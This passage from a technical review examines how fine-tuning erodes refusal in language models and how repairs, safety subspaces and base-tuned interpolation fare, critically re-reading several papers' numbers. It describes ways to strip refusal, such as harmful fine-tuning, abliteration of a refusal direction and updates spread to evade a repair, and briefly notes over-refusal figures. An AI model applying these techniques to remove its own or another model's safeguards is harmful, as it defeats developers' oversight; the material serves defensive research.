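Small changes in the fine-tuning weakened the repair, even though they were not meant to evade it. On Llama, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after a short run on attention weights, 74% when the run also changed the MLP weights, and 35% when that broader training went on for longer. When an attacker spread the update over more directions to evade the repair, it recovered nothing.

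Removing four directions worked better when the training data mixed harmful and ordinary examples, restoring refusal to 98–100% in nine runs on Llama. But the minimum number of directions that had to be removed varied from one to four, and the update's singular values didn't indicate how many a given model needed.

The loss in performance on the ordinary task depended on how Lee and colleagues measured it. When they removed the smallest sufficient number, the model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement in writing answers that overlapped with the reference answers.

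They also tried to predict when the two-direction repair would fail. They measured how evenly each update spread its energy and set an alarm threshold using 75 harmless fine-tuning runs on Llama. The repair failed on 14 updates. The alarm caught all three that were deliberately spread but missed the other 11. Ten of those 11 came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning and were about as concentrated as harmless updates. Altaf similarly found that the shape of an update is a poor guide to what the model learned.

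## The search for separate safety directions in the weights

Lee and colleagues repaired damaged models by removing the strongest directions of the harmful update, which they had to recalculate for every training run. If a small, fixed set of directions in weight space affected safety and little else, a developer could identify it once and use it to filter every later update. Researchers call such a set a safety subspace, and they disagree about whether one exists.

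### Projecting an update

Most methods start from the weight difference between a safer and a less safe version of the same model. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions of each matrix's difference by strength, and the k strongest output directions define the candidate subspace. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the two projections are

P = UUᵀ and P⊥ = I − P,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. For a later update ΔW, PΔW is the part inside the subspace and P⊥ΔW is the part outside it.

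Suppose a layer's output has two dimensions and the strongest direction of the weight difference is u = (0.8, 0.6). Fine-tuning then adds (1, 2) to one column of the matrix. The component along u is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, so the part inside the subspace spanned by u is 2u = (1.6, 1.2) and the part outside is (−0.6, 0.8). Their squared lengths are 4 and 1, so 80% of the update's energy is inside the subspace.

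An update inside an alignment subspace could strengthen alignment or undo it, because a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it. If u points from the less safe model towards the safer one, 2u and −2u both lie entirely within the subspace, but −2u would push the weights back towards the less safe model. Some methods keep the part of an update that lies inside the subspace, while others discard it.

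### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, made an influential early attempt to isolate safety directions in the weights. For each matrix that LoRA adapts, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get a difference V, which they assume captures safety. After fine-tuning, they replace a matrix's update with its projection onto V's subspace if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold.

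Safe LoRA needs no safety data or extra training. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, applied Safe LoRA, and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 (safest) to 5. The average was 1.055, close to the original chat model's. They needed to project only about 11% of the layers in this model, and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

However, the formulas give reason to doubt that a safety subspace explains this success. Safe LoRA uses all of V instead of its k strongest directions, so the exact projection is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, and weight differences such as V usually have full rank. When V is square and has full rank, this expression equals the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The exact formula still gave a low harm score of 1.18, perhaps because of numerical error in computing the inverse.

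By default, Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. Unlike a true projection, it multiplies the part of the update along each direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. For a square matrix, the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square change that post-training made to a single weight, so if that change was 0.001, the average factor is also 0.001. The update shrinks less along the strongest directions, but the method deletes nearly all of it along most directions, which returns the chosen matrices almost to their aligned values. That could restore safety even if V's directions were unrelated to safety.

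Safe LoRA also seems fairly insensitive to where V comes from. Results hardly changed when Hsu and colleagues replaced the base model with a chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that for Qwen-2, most projections were identical whether the subspace was built with the base model or a safety-tuned model. Perhaps all these differences capture the same safety subspace, but the results would be just as insensitive if projection simply deleted the fine-tuning updates. Resetting the chosen matrices to their aligned values, without using V, would be a useful control.

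### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, measured how far three chat models could move in two directions before they became unsafe. The alignment direction is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. The harmful direction is the weights of a chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples minus those of the original chat model. On a common scale, the models tolerated these movements:

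| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The safe region is thus 13 to 67 times longer in one direction than in the other, and Yang and colleagues call it a narrow safety basin. This is good evidence that direction matters, but weaker evidence that the alignment direction is special. Harmful training had already selected the other direction for its ability to break safety, and chat models also tolerate random perturbations of limited size. Moving backward along the alignment direction eventually reaches the base model, so the tolerance there must have a limit too.

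Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful updates avoid the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 harmful examples from four datasets. The cosine between the updates and the alignment direction averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for "random" directions. They take this gap as a sign that the alignment direction encodes safety.

The random directions in their safety plots are Gaussian noise, rescaled layer by layer to match the size of the weights. If the cosine comparison used the same noise, 0.0085 is far too large. The cosine between two unrelated lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n in size and is negative as often as positive. For one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that size is 0.00024, and for a whole model it is smaller still. The reported figure is at least 35 times larger and almost identical each time, so it can't be an ordinary cosine with Gaussian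 noise. It might be an average of absolute values over much shorter vectors. By the 0.00024 standard, harmful updates are no closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than noise is. Harmless updates can also be close to perpendicular, as Altaf's instruction and Wikipedia updates were to each other.

The AsFT method adds a penalty to the training loss:

β‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where C is Safe LoRA's faster formula and β sets the strength. The intention is to allow changes along the alignment direction and discourage all others. Yang and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the data. The averages were:

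| Method | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| AsFT | 6.9% | 65.6% |

AsFT looks like a useful defence, but the alignment direction may not be why it works. C is close to zero in most directions, so I − C is close to the identity and the penalty is close to β‖ΔW‖², which discourages any change to the weights. Strong penalties do interfere with learning. On a news classification task, raising β from 1 to 100 lowered the share of harmful answers from 4.0% to 0.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 74.5%.

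As a check, Yang and colleagues penalized changes along the alignment direction instead, and harmful answers stayed common at every penalty strength. But if they used the same C, that penalty would have been close to zero, so it would have had little effect. They would need to compare AsFT with an equally strong penalty on the whole update.

Safety classifiers can also misjudge very short answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter or word, and Llama-Guard rated many of these answers unsafe. Two of AsFT's four tasks also train models to give short labels. The distortion is probably small for the news task, where only 2.4% of answers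 were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmfulness tended to rise in the first one or two passes through the data and then fall, ending near its starting level in both 8-billion-parameter models. The amount of harmfulness a defence appears to reverse therefore depends partly on when training stops.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) argues for separation by comparing the strongest directions of a safety update with those of the model's own weight matrices. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA and above 0.4 when it used full fine-tuning. A LoRA safety update may therefore spare general abilities by avoiding the directions the model relies on most. But both kinds of training taught safety, so the separation seems to come from LoRA rather than from safety.

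### Projections with random controls

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether these subspaces affect safety specifically. They took candidate subspaces from the difference between the base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models, and from base models they had tuned only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the safer models separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs.

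The parallel projection kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. One control replaced the strongest directions with randomly chosen singular vectors of the same difference, and another used directions from a random matrix. Subspaces of the same size kept about the same share of an update's energy, so any difference in behaviour had to come from which directions they contained.

For Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the average harm score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping the half of the update in the strongest alignment directions gave 2.61, which is 52% of the increase. Half of the directions from a random matrix gave 2.15, or 25%. The same calculation for all five aligned models gives these shares:

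| Model | Maths gain kept, alignment directions | Maths gain kept, random matrix | Harm increase kept, alignment directions | Harm increase kept, random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. If they affected only safety, they would have had no advantage in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates along these directions strongly change behaviour, whatever the model is being trained to do. The results also count against the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, because keeping the part of a harmful update inside the alignment subspace left the models more harmful than keeping a random part with the same energy.

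In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. That could reflect something specific to safety, but the accuracies are rounded and some of the gains were small. Qwen2.5 7B improved by only seven points in total, so each point counts for 14% in the table.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the orthogonal projection, which removes the part of an update inside the subspace. They applied it to updates from training on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. As they removed more directions, accuracy and harmfulness both fell. Removing alignment directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so the alignment subspace was a worse filter than a random one.

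General damage doesn't explain the pattern. In the two models checked for this, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models refused no more than about 6% of harmless prompts. The pattern also held in a Llama 3.2 1B model trained for safety with DPO and in single-layer projections of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Overlap between updates

A safety subspace might still exist outside the strongest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the strongest directions of different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are k₁ and k₂ perpendicular directions of length 1, the overlap is

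‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For example, two lines at 60 degrees have an overlap of cos²60° = 0.25. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. This is 0.5 for two lines in a plane, so lines at 60 degrees overlap less than average.

If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should change the same directions as alignment training. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But in the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. In the models tuned on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the mathematics and safety updates.

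These comparisons are less convincing than the projections. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same weights and came from similar short training runs, which may explain why they share directions. The models tuned on safe answers were also not very safe. Tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scored 1.74, so the "safety update" may contain little change related to safety.

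Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlaps between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Their measure gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a single direction that separates the two groups. They accept that such directions can control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the existence of a stable, small subspace that encodes only safety and that a developer could edit without affecting useful skills.

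### Removing one direction

The clearest apparent counterexample comes from Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, a study mainly about merging. They didn't take their subspace from post-training. They used a public "abliterated" version of each model, which someone had edited to remove the refusal direction, and subtracted its weights from the original's. They then removed only the strongest direction of this difference from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

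| Measure | Original | One direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, 400 HarmBench requests | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.74 | 0.73 |

An attack counted as successful only if both judge models rated the response unsafe, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain the rise. Refusal depended heavily on this direction, while performance on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly did.

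However, the way Ma and colleagues built the subspace largely guarantees this result. Standard abliteration replaces each matrix W that writes to the running vector with W − rrᵀW, where r is the refusal direction. Subtracting the edited matrix from the original gives rrᵀW, whose only output direction is r, so removing r from the original recreates the abliterated model.

The numbers fit this explanation. A closely related abliterated model had an attack success rate of 0.61, close to the control's 0.64. In one of their merges, 57 of the model's 339 weight arrays had changed mainly inside the subspace. This 28-layer model has exactly 57 arrays that write to the running vector, counting two output matrices per layer and the token embeddings. The control therefore nearly repeats the weight edit by Arditi and colleagues, and gives little independent evidence about where post-training put safety.

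Ma and colleagues provide better evidence on that point by measuring what share of other updates' energy lies inside the subspace. Fine-tuning on mathematics, code, medicine, finance or law gave about 0.001, roughly what chance would give for a few directions out of thousands. They also tested six public models that other developers had altered to reduce refusal:

| Altered version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of energy in the subspace | Attack success rate |
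|---|---|---|
| Abliterated with the same recipe | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Josiefied abliterated, version 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Nerd-uncensored, version 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Josiefied abliterated, version 1 | 0.003 | 0.21 |
| Nerd-uncensored, version 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.42 |
| Orion, uncensored by fine-tuning | 0.001 | 0.63 |

Orion complied with about as many harmful requests as the model abliterated with the same recipe, but its weight change lay almost entirely outside the subspace, like that of a mathematics model. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore break refusal, as removing the refusal direction does, without changing the weights mainly along that direction, and a filter built from the direction would miss a model changed this way.

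### Two kinds of subspace

The two studies are compatible because their subspaces come from different sources. Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from all of post-training or from safety tuning. Their results suggest that the strongest directions of such updates affect useful and harmful learning alike, so filtering through them can't selectively block harm. Ma and colleagues took theirs from an edit designed only to stop refusals. Their control supports the narrower claim that refusal in one finished model depends on a direction that hardly affects mathematics or general knowledge.

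The projection tests could easily miss a single refusal direction. Even the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tried contained 1% of the possible directions, or about 40 in many of Llama 2 7B's matrices, and the refusal direction may not be among the strongest directions of post-training. A researcher could connect the two results by removing the refusal direction only from the difference between the base and tuned models, adding the remainder to the base, and testing whether the resulting model still refuses.

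A developer may be able to preserve refusal during fine-tuning without a safety subspace of either kind. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) records the activations x that enter a layer on harmful prompts, then allows only weight updates with ΔWx = 0, so the layer's output on those prompts stays the same. The method doesn't require safety to have its own directions, but it preserves the output only while earlier layers keep producing the same activations, and only for prompts similar to the recorded ones.

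## Interpolation between the base and the tuned model

Interpolation is the most direct test of partial reversion because it shrinks the whole weight difference between the base and tuned models by the same proportion, whereas projection methods delete some directions of the update and keep the rest. The interpolated weights are θ(λ) = θ_base + λτ, where τ is the change from post-training, so a λ of 0.9 undoes a tenth of the change to each weight. Interpolation takes no further training, so researchers can easily make a series of intermediate models and test each one.

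Post-training often makes a model worse at some things it could do before, which is known as the alignment tax. Moving the weights part of the way back toward the base model can recover some of the lost ability. Few studies have measured how refusal changes as the weights move back.

### Why the intermediate models work

A network's weights depend on one another, so a mixture of two working networks could easily be a broken one. Researchers test for this with the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines for two models A and B with similar losses as

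max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. If both models have a loss of 2.0 and the worst model between them has 2.6, the barrier is 0.6. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero.

The condition that the losses be similar matters here because a base model and its tuned version can have very different losses on chat data. If the loss falls steadily from 3.0 at the base model to 2.0 at the tuned one, the formula gives a barrier of 0.5, even though no intermediate model is worse than the base. For such pairs, it makes more sense to check whether the loss rises above a straight line between the two endpoint values.

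According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear mode connectivity usually appears when two models share the early part of their training, or when someone has reordered one model's units to match the other's. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates the first case with image classifiers. It trained copies of one partly trained network separately to the end, and loss stayed low along the straight line between them if they split late enough, though not necessarily very late, in training. A tuned model shares all of pre-training with its base. Independently trained language models don't share this early training, so *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) matches their internal symmetries before interpolating.

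Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested an early language-model example. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then interpolated between the two. The text stayed about as fluent all the way along, while its sentiment moved smoothly from negative to positive. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a first-order approximation holds. For any smooth property f of the model,

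f(θ_base + λτ) ≈ f(θ_base) + λ ∇f · τ,

where ∇f is the gradient of f at the base model, so f changes in proportion to λ. In line with this, mixing the weights changed the sentiment almost exactly as mixing the outputs did.

Post-training can move the weights much further than fine-tuning on film reviews does, however. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the Instruct and Thinking versions of two Qwen3 models. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version reasons at length. The weight difference was 7.9% of the size of the Instruct weights in the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% in the 30-billion-parameter pair, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of fine-tuned models that others had merged successfully. They expected such large differences to cause problems, but every model they interpolated between the two versions worked.

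Distance from a working model doesn't by itself determine whether a model works. Lan and colleagues also dropped a random half of the entries in the weight difference and doubled the rest to compensate. The dropped entries leave their weights at the Instruct values, and the doubled ones overshoot the Thinking values by the original difference, so the resulting model is as far from the Thinking model as the Instruct model is. Yet it almost entirely lost the ability to produce language. Linear interpolation seems to be an unusually safe way to move between the two models.

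### Smooth changes and abrupt behaviour

A model can stay fluent along the whole line and still stop refusing at some point on it. The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a harmful request leaves a model with two likely openings, "I cannot" and "Sure", and the margin is the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. It is −3 in the base model and +1 in the tuned one. If it rises evenly along the line, then

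margin(λ) = −3 + 4λ,

which reaches zero at λ = 0.75. A model that always picks the likelier opening complies at every λ below 0.75 and refuses at every λ above it. Nothing special happens to the weights at that point.

Three things would make a measured curve less abrupt. Models often sample their answers, and with sampling this model would refuse about 27% of the time at λ = 0.5, 50% at 0.75 and 73% at 1. Real margins may not rise in a straight line. A test also contains many prompts with different margins, and the more spread out their thresholds are, the more gradually the refusal rate climbs.

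The threshold also depends on the size of the tuned model's margin. If post-training had raised the margin to +9 instead of +1, the threshold would be at λ = 0.25, and the model would keep refusing for the first three quarters of the way back to the base model. A flat refusal rate near λ = 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model's preference for refusing is unchanged, because that preference may be shrinking steadily without having reached zero.

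Reasoning performance changed steeply when Lan and colleagues interpolated from Instruct (λ = 0) to Thinking (λ = 1). Accuracy on competition mathematics and answer length both changed slowly at first, then rose quickly between about λ = 0.6 and 0.7. They resampled that interval in steps of 0.01, with 20 repeats at each step. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on the harder AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, scores did not begin to rise substantially until about 0.69.

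Lan and colleagues compare this with abilities that emerge suddenly during training. They suggest that interpolation approximates the checkpoints on a training run from Instruct to Thinking, though they acknowledge that the developers didn't train the models that way. A simpler explanation, that the model gets steadily better at each step of a solution, may be enough. If a solution needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct solution from 35% to 90%. With fifty steps, it rises from 0.5% to 61%. The score would then seem to jump suddenly, and the jump would come later on harder problems.

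Refusal doesn't depend on such a chain of correct steps, so its curve may have a different shape. But Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether the rest is harmful, so a small change in one early prediction can still reverse the outcome.

### Accuracy, calibration and instruction following

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) report the most detailed sweep from base to tuned models. They argue that the alignment tax includes a loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is always 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5.

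They interpolated between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Most of their results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line, but the difference is tiny for models this similar. If two sets of weights have equal length and differ by 10% of it, the midpoint of the straight line is about 0.1% shorter than the midpoint of the arc. These are the results for Gemma-3-12B, on MMLU-Pro (a harder, ten-option version of MMLU), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count) and ToxiGen:

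| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Post-training lowered this model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 2.5 points and made it drastically overconfident. A merge halfway between the base and tuned models was more accurate than either, and its calibration error was half the tuned model's. The accuracy gain is unlikely to be due to chance in picking the best of nine merges, because accuracy stayed above that of both original models from λ = 0.1 to 0.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuned models sit in a sharp minimum of the loss and base models in a flatter one, so moving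 back toward the base makes predictions less extreme, but they didn't measure the sharpness.

They also recommend λ = 0.5 as a default that works well across benchmarks, but at that setting Gemma-3-12B lost just over half of what post-training had added to its IFEval score. The interpolated model is therefore an improvement over the tuned model only for someone who cares more about knowledge and calibration than about instruction following.

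At λ = 0.9, Gemma-3-12B kept almost all of its instruction following, but it is one of the most favourable cases:

| Model | IFEval, base | IFEval, λ = 0.9 | IFEval, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.9% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.4% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.7% | 26.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.9% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 56.8% | 71.4% |
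| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 39.2% | 73.0% |

Undoing a tenth of the weight change removed about half of the gain in the Llama model and nearly four fifths of it in the smallest Qwen. Some of these drops may be thresholds of the kind in the illustration. Others may come from the test setup, as the Qwen2.5-7B results suggest. Spherical and straight-line interpolation gave MMLU-Pro scores within about 0.2 points of each other at every λ, as expected from nearly identical weights. Yet on IFEval at λ = 0.6, the spherical merge scored 53.4% and the straight-line merge 32.7%. The straight-line scores also fell from 43.3% at λ = 0.3 to 27.0% at 0.4, then rose to 50.1% at 0.5. Such similar weights can't plausibly produce such different scores, so the prompts or chat format may have varied between runs.

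### The ToxiGen drop

The most alarming result in the Gemma table is the drop in ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2 when λ goes from 1 to 0.9, while instruction following barely changes. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of generated toxicity. If that is right, a slight reversion would make a capable assistant far more toxic.

The scoring makes this reading doubtful. Hu and colleagues ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard testing program. In its *ToxiGen* task, the model only classifies statements as hateful or not. Such tasks typically compare the probabilities of fixed answers, like "no" and "yes" in the example from lm-evaluation-harness' *your first task*, so the model writes no text that could be toxic.

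Gemma's scores support this explanation. They were 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 43.3 at 0.4 and 0.5. This near-constant score suggests that the model gave the same answer to almost every statement, and that this answer was right for 43.2% of them. Always giving the opposite answer would score 56.8, close to the 58 that Gemma reached at λ = 0.8 and 0.9. If so, the merged models moved from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other, and only the tuned model could do the task.

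The jump at the end could come from a threshold, since a yes-or-no answer flips when the margin between the two words crosses zero, or from a change of prompt format. Chat models expect special markers around the user's message, and a tuned model may classify well with them and poorly without them. Hu and colleagues don't report whether they used the same markers for the merges as for the official tuned models. Two observations suggest a difference in format. Qwen2.5-7B shows almost the same jump, from 58.1 at λ = 0.9 to 82.8 at 1, after staying between 57.8 and 59.3 for all nine merges. Gemma's calibration error on MMLU-Pro also changes by 0.103 between λ = 0.9 and 1, compared with 0.035 in the step before and 0.015 in the step after.

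Evaluating the model at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 in the same format as at λ = 1 would show whether the jump is real. Until then, the 28-point drop is a good reason to test merged models for safety, but it is poor evidence that they are no longer safe.

### The base model as a safety floor

Hu and colleagues argue that reverting a model can't do much harm. They call the base model a "Safety Floor" because it is already public, and say that any merge between it and the tuned model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone."

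Their own results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite fit. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so a lower score is safer:

| Qwen2.5-7B | ToxiGen (higher is better) | WMDP (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| λ = 0.2 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| λ = 0.4 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| λ = 0.7 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| λ = 0.9 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Tuned | 82.8 | 58.4 |

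All nine merges scored below both parents on ToxiGen, and six of the nine scored above both on WMDP. In Gemma-3-12B, all nine merges scored above both parents on WMDP. The differences are at most 2.6 points and could partly be noise, so they don't show that merging is dangerous, but they do contradict the word "inherently". A property of a nonlinear network doesn't have to stay between its values in the two parents. Hu and colleagues rely on this when they report merges that beat both parents on MMLU-Pro. WMDP also tests knowledge, so a merge that recovers more general knowledge may well recover more hazardous knowledge too.

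The comparison also leaves out how useful the model is to an attacker. A base model often rambles instead of answering. If a merge followed instructions as well as an assistant but refused no more often than the base, it would be more useful to an attacker than the base, even if it scored the same on both tests.

The argument is stronger as a claim about what merging newly makes possible, since anyone who can merge the two models already has the tuned weights and can remove refusal by training them on a few dozen harmful examples. It does not show that a company can safely replace its tuned assistant with a merge, because the company's users were previously using the tuned model, not the base.

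### Refusal between Llama 2 and its chat version

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated in 20 steps between the base model Llama-2-7B and its tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat, and tested whether each resulting model refused 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. When the prompts used the chat model's format, the attack success rate stayed the same for some distance around the chat model. They had expected even small movements to matter, because harmful fine-tuning so easily breaks the same model's safety.

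Peng and colleagues scored the responses by matching refusal phrases, and the base model's results show another way this method can fail. The chat format includes a system prompt with safety guidelines. In this format, the base model's attack success rate was below 100% because it repeated the prompt, and the scorer wrongly counted phrases from it as refusals. To check for such effects, the researchers also ran the sweep without any chat format, and the chat model was again much safer than the base model.

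This error makes models near the base look safer than they are. It is less likely to explain the flat part near the chat model, which actually refuses most of these requests. But phrase matching can't detect when a model apologizes and then complies, and 80 requests are too few to reveal a small rise in harmful answers. Even if none of the 80 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could be almost 4%.

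The illustration predicts this flat region for a model with large margins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with the same few words, and AdvBench requests are blatant, so the model may prefer refusing by a wide margin. Less obviously harmful requests would presumably have smaller margins and flip sooner. The system prompt probably adds to the margin, since it greatly reduced harmful answers from the Llama-2 models whose refusal direction Arditi and colleagues had removed. The result may not hold for models that refuse less firmly or run without such a prompt.

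It doesn't conflict with the ease of harmful fine-tuning either. That training moves the weights in a direction that undermines refusal, and Yang and colleagues found that chat models tolerate much less movement that way than along the line to the base model. (Peng and colleagues also found a safe region in random directions, which involves noise instead of reversion.)

The two sweeps therefore don't really contradict each other. Peng and colleagues counted refusals in a heavily safety-trained model from 2023, while the ToxiGen scores of Gemma and Qwen most likely reflect how well those models classify text. More recent work has concentrated on other behaviours. For example, Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues scale down instruction tuning in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* to study how well models learn from examples in the prompt.

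The closest recent measurement of refusal comes from *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes outputs instead of weights. During generation, the method combines a Llama-3.1-8B model's next-token scores with those of a separate aligned model, and a coefficient α sets the aligned model's influence. On its own, the Llama model refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests. Refusals rose to 41.2% at α = 0.1, 81.0% at 0.25 and 94.4% at 0.5, then levelled off at 93.5% at 0.75. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 6.7% for the Llama model alone to 24.4% at α = 0.5.

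As expected, the curve rises steeply and then plateaus. If weight interpolation worked the same way, a tuned model could move halfway back to its base and lose few explicit refusals. But mixing outputs leaves both models intact, while mixing weights changes each layer and the input it receives. In Zhou's experiments, the tuned late layers had much less effect when they followed the base model's early layers than when they followed the tuned early layers, so refusal could fade sooner when all the layers revert together.

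### Averaging layers separately

A developer can stop short of the base model and can treat layers differently. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) reverted only the last stage of post-training. They gave OpenLLaMA-3B supervised fine-tuning, then trained it to score higher on a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They interpolated between the supervised model (λ = 0) and the model after this second stage (λ = 1), so the sweeps never include the raw base model.

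As the reward rose during training, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training with LoRA. Averaging the weights from before and after this training gave a better trade-off between reward and these abilities than nearly all of them. It also beat replaying pre-training text during the second stage on two of three benchmarks, although they replayed up to four times as much text as there was reward-training data.

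They then averaged one third of the network at a time and left the rest at λ = 1. Averaging the middle or last third gave different trade-offs between reward and the other skills. Averaging only the first third, layers 1–8 of 26, improved both. Their explanation is that early layers compute basic features that all tasks share, so averaging combines two useful versions of those features.

Their method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each third its own coefficient. It fixes the average of the three, which roughly fixes the amount of reversion, and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Splitting the network into six or nine parts instead worked slightly worse, probably because the search overfitted to the reward model. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, the results were:

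| Zephyr-7B-β | Original | Averaged by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4's answers | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Common sense (accuracy) | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 36.6 | 37.2 |

These gains are small, but none of them reduced another. Before copying the recipe, it is worth checking which model the coefficient applies to. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2, and their formula multiplies the later model's weights by it, which would keep only a fifth of the second stage's changes to the weights. Their remark that this doesn't hurt alignment would be less surprising if 0.2 were the earlier model's share.

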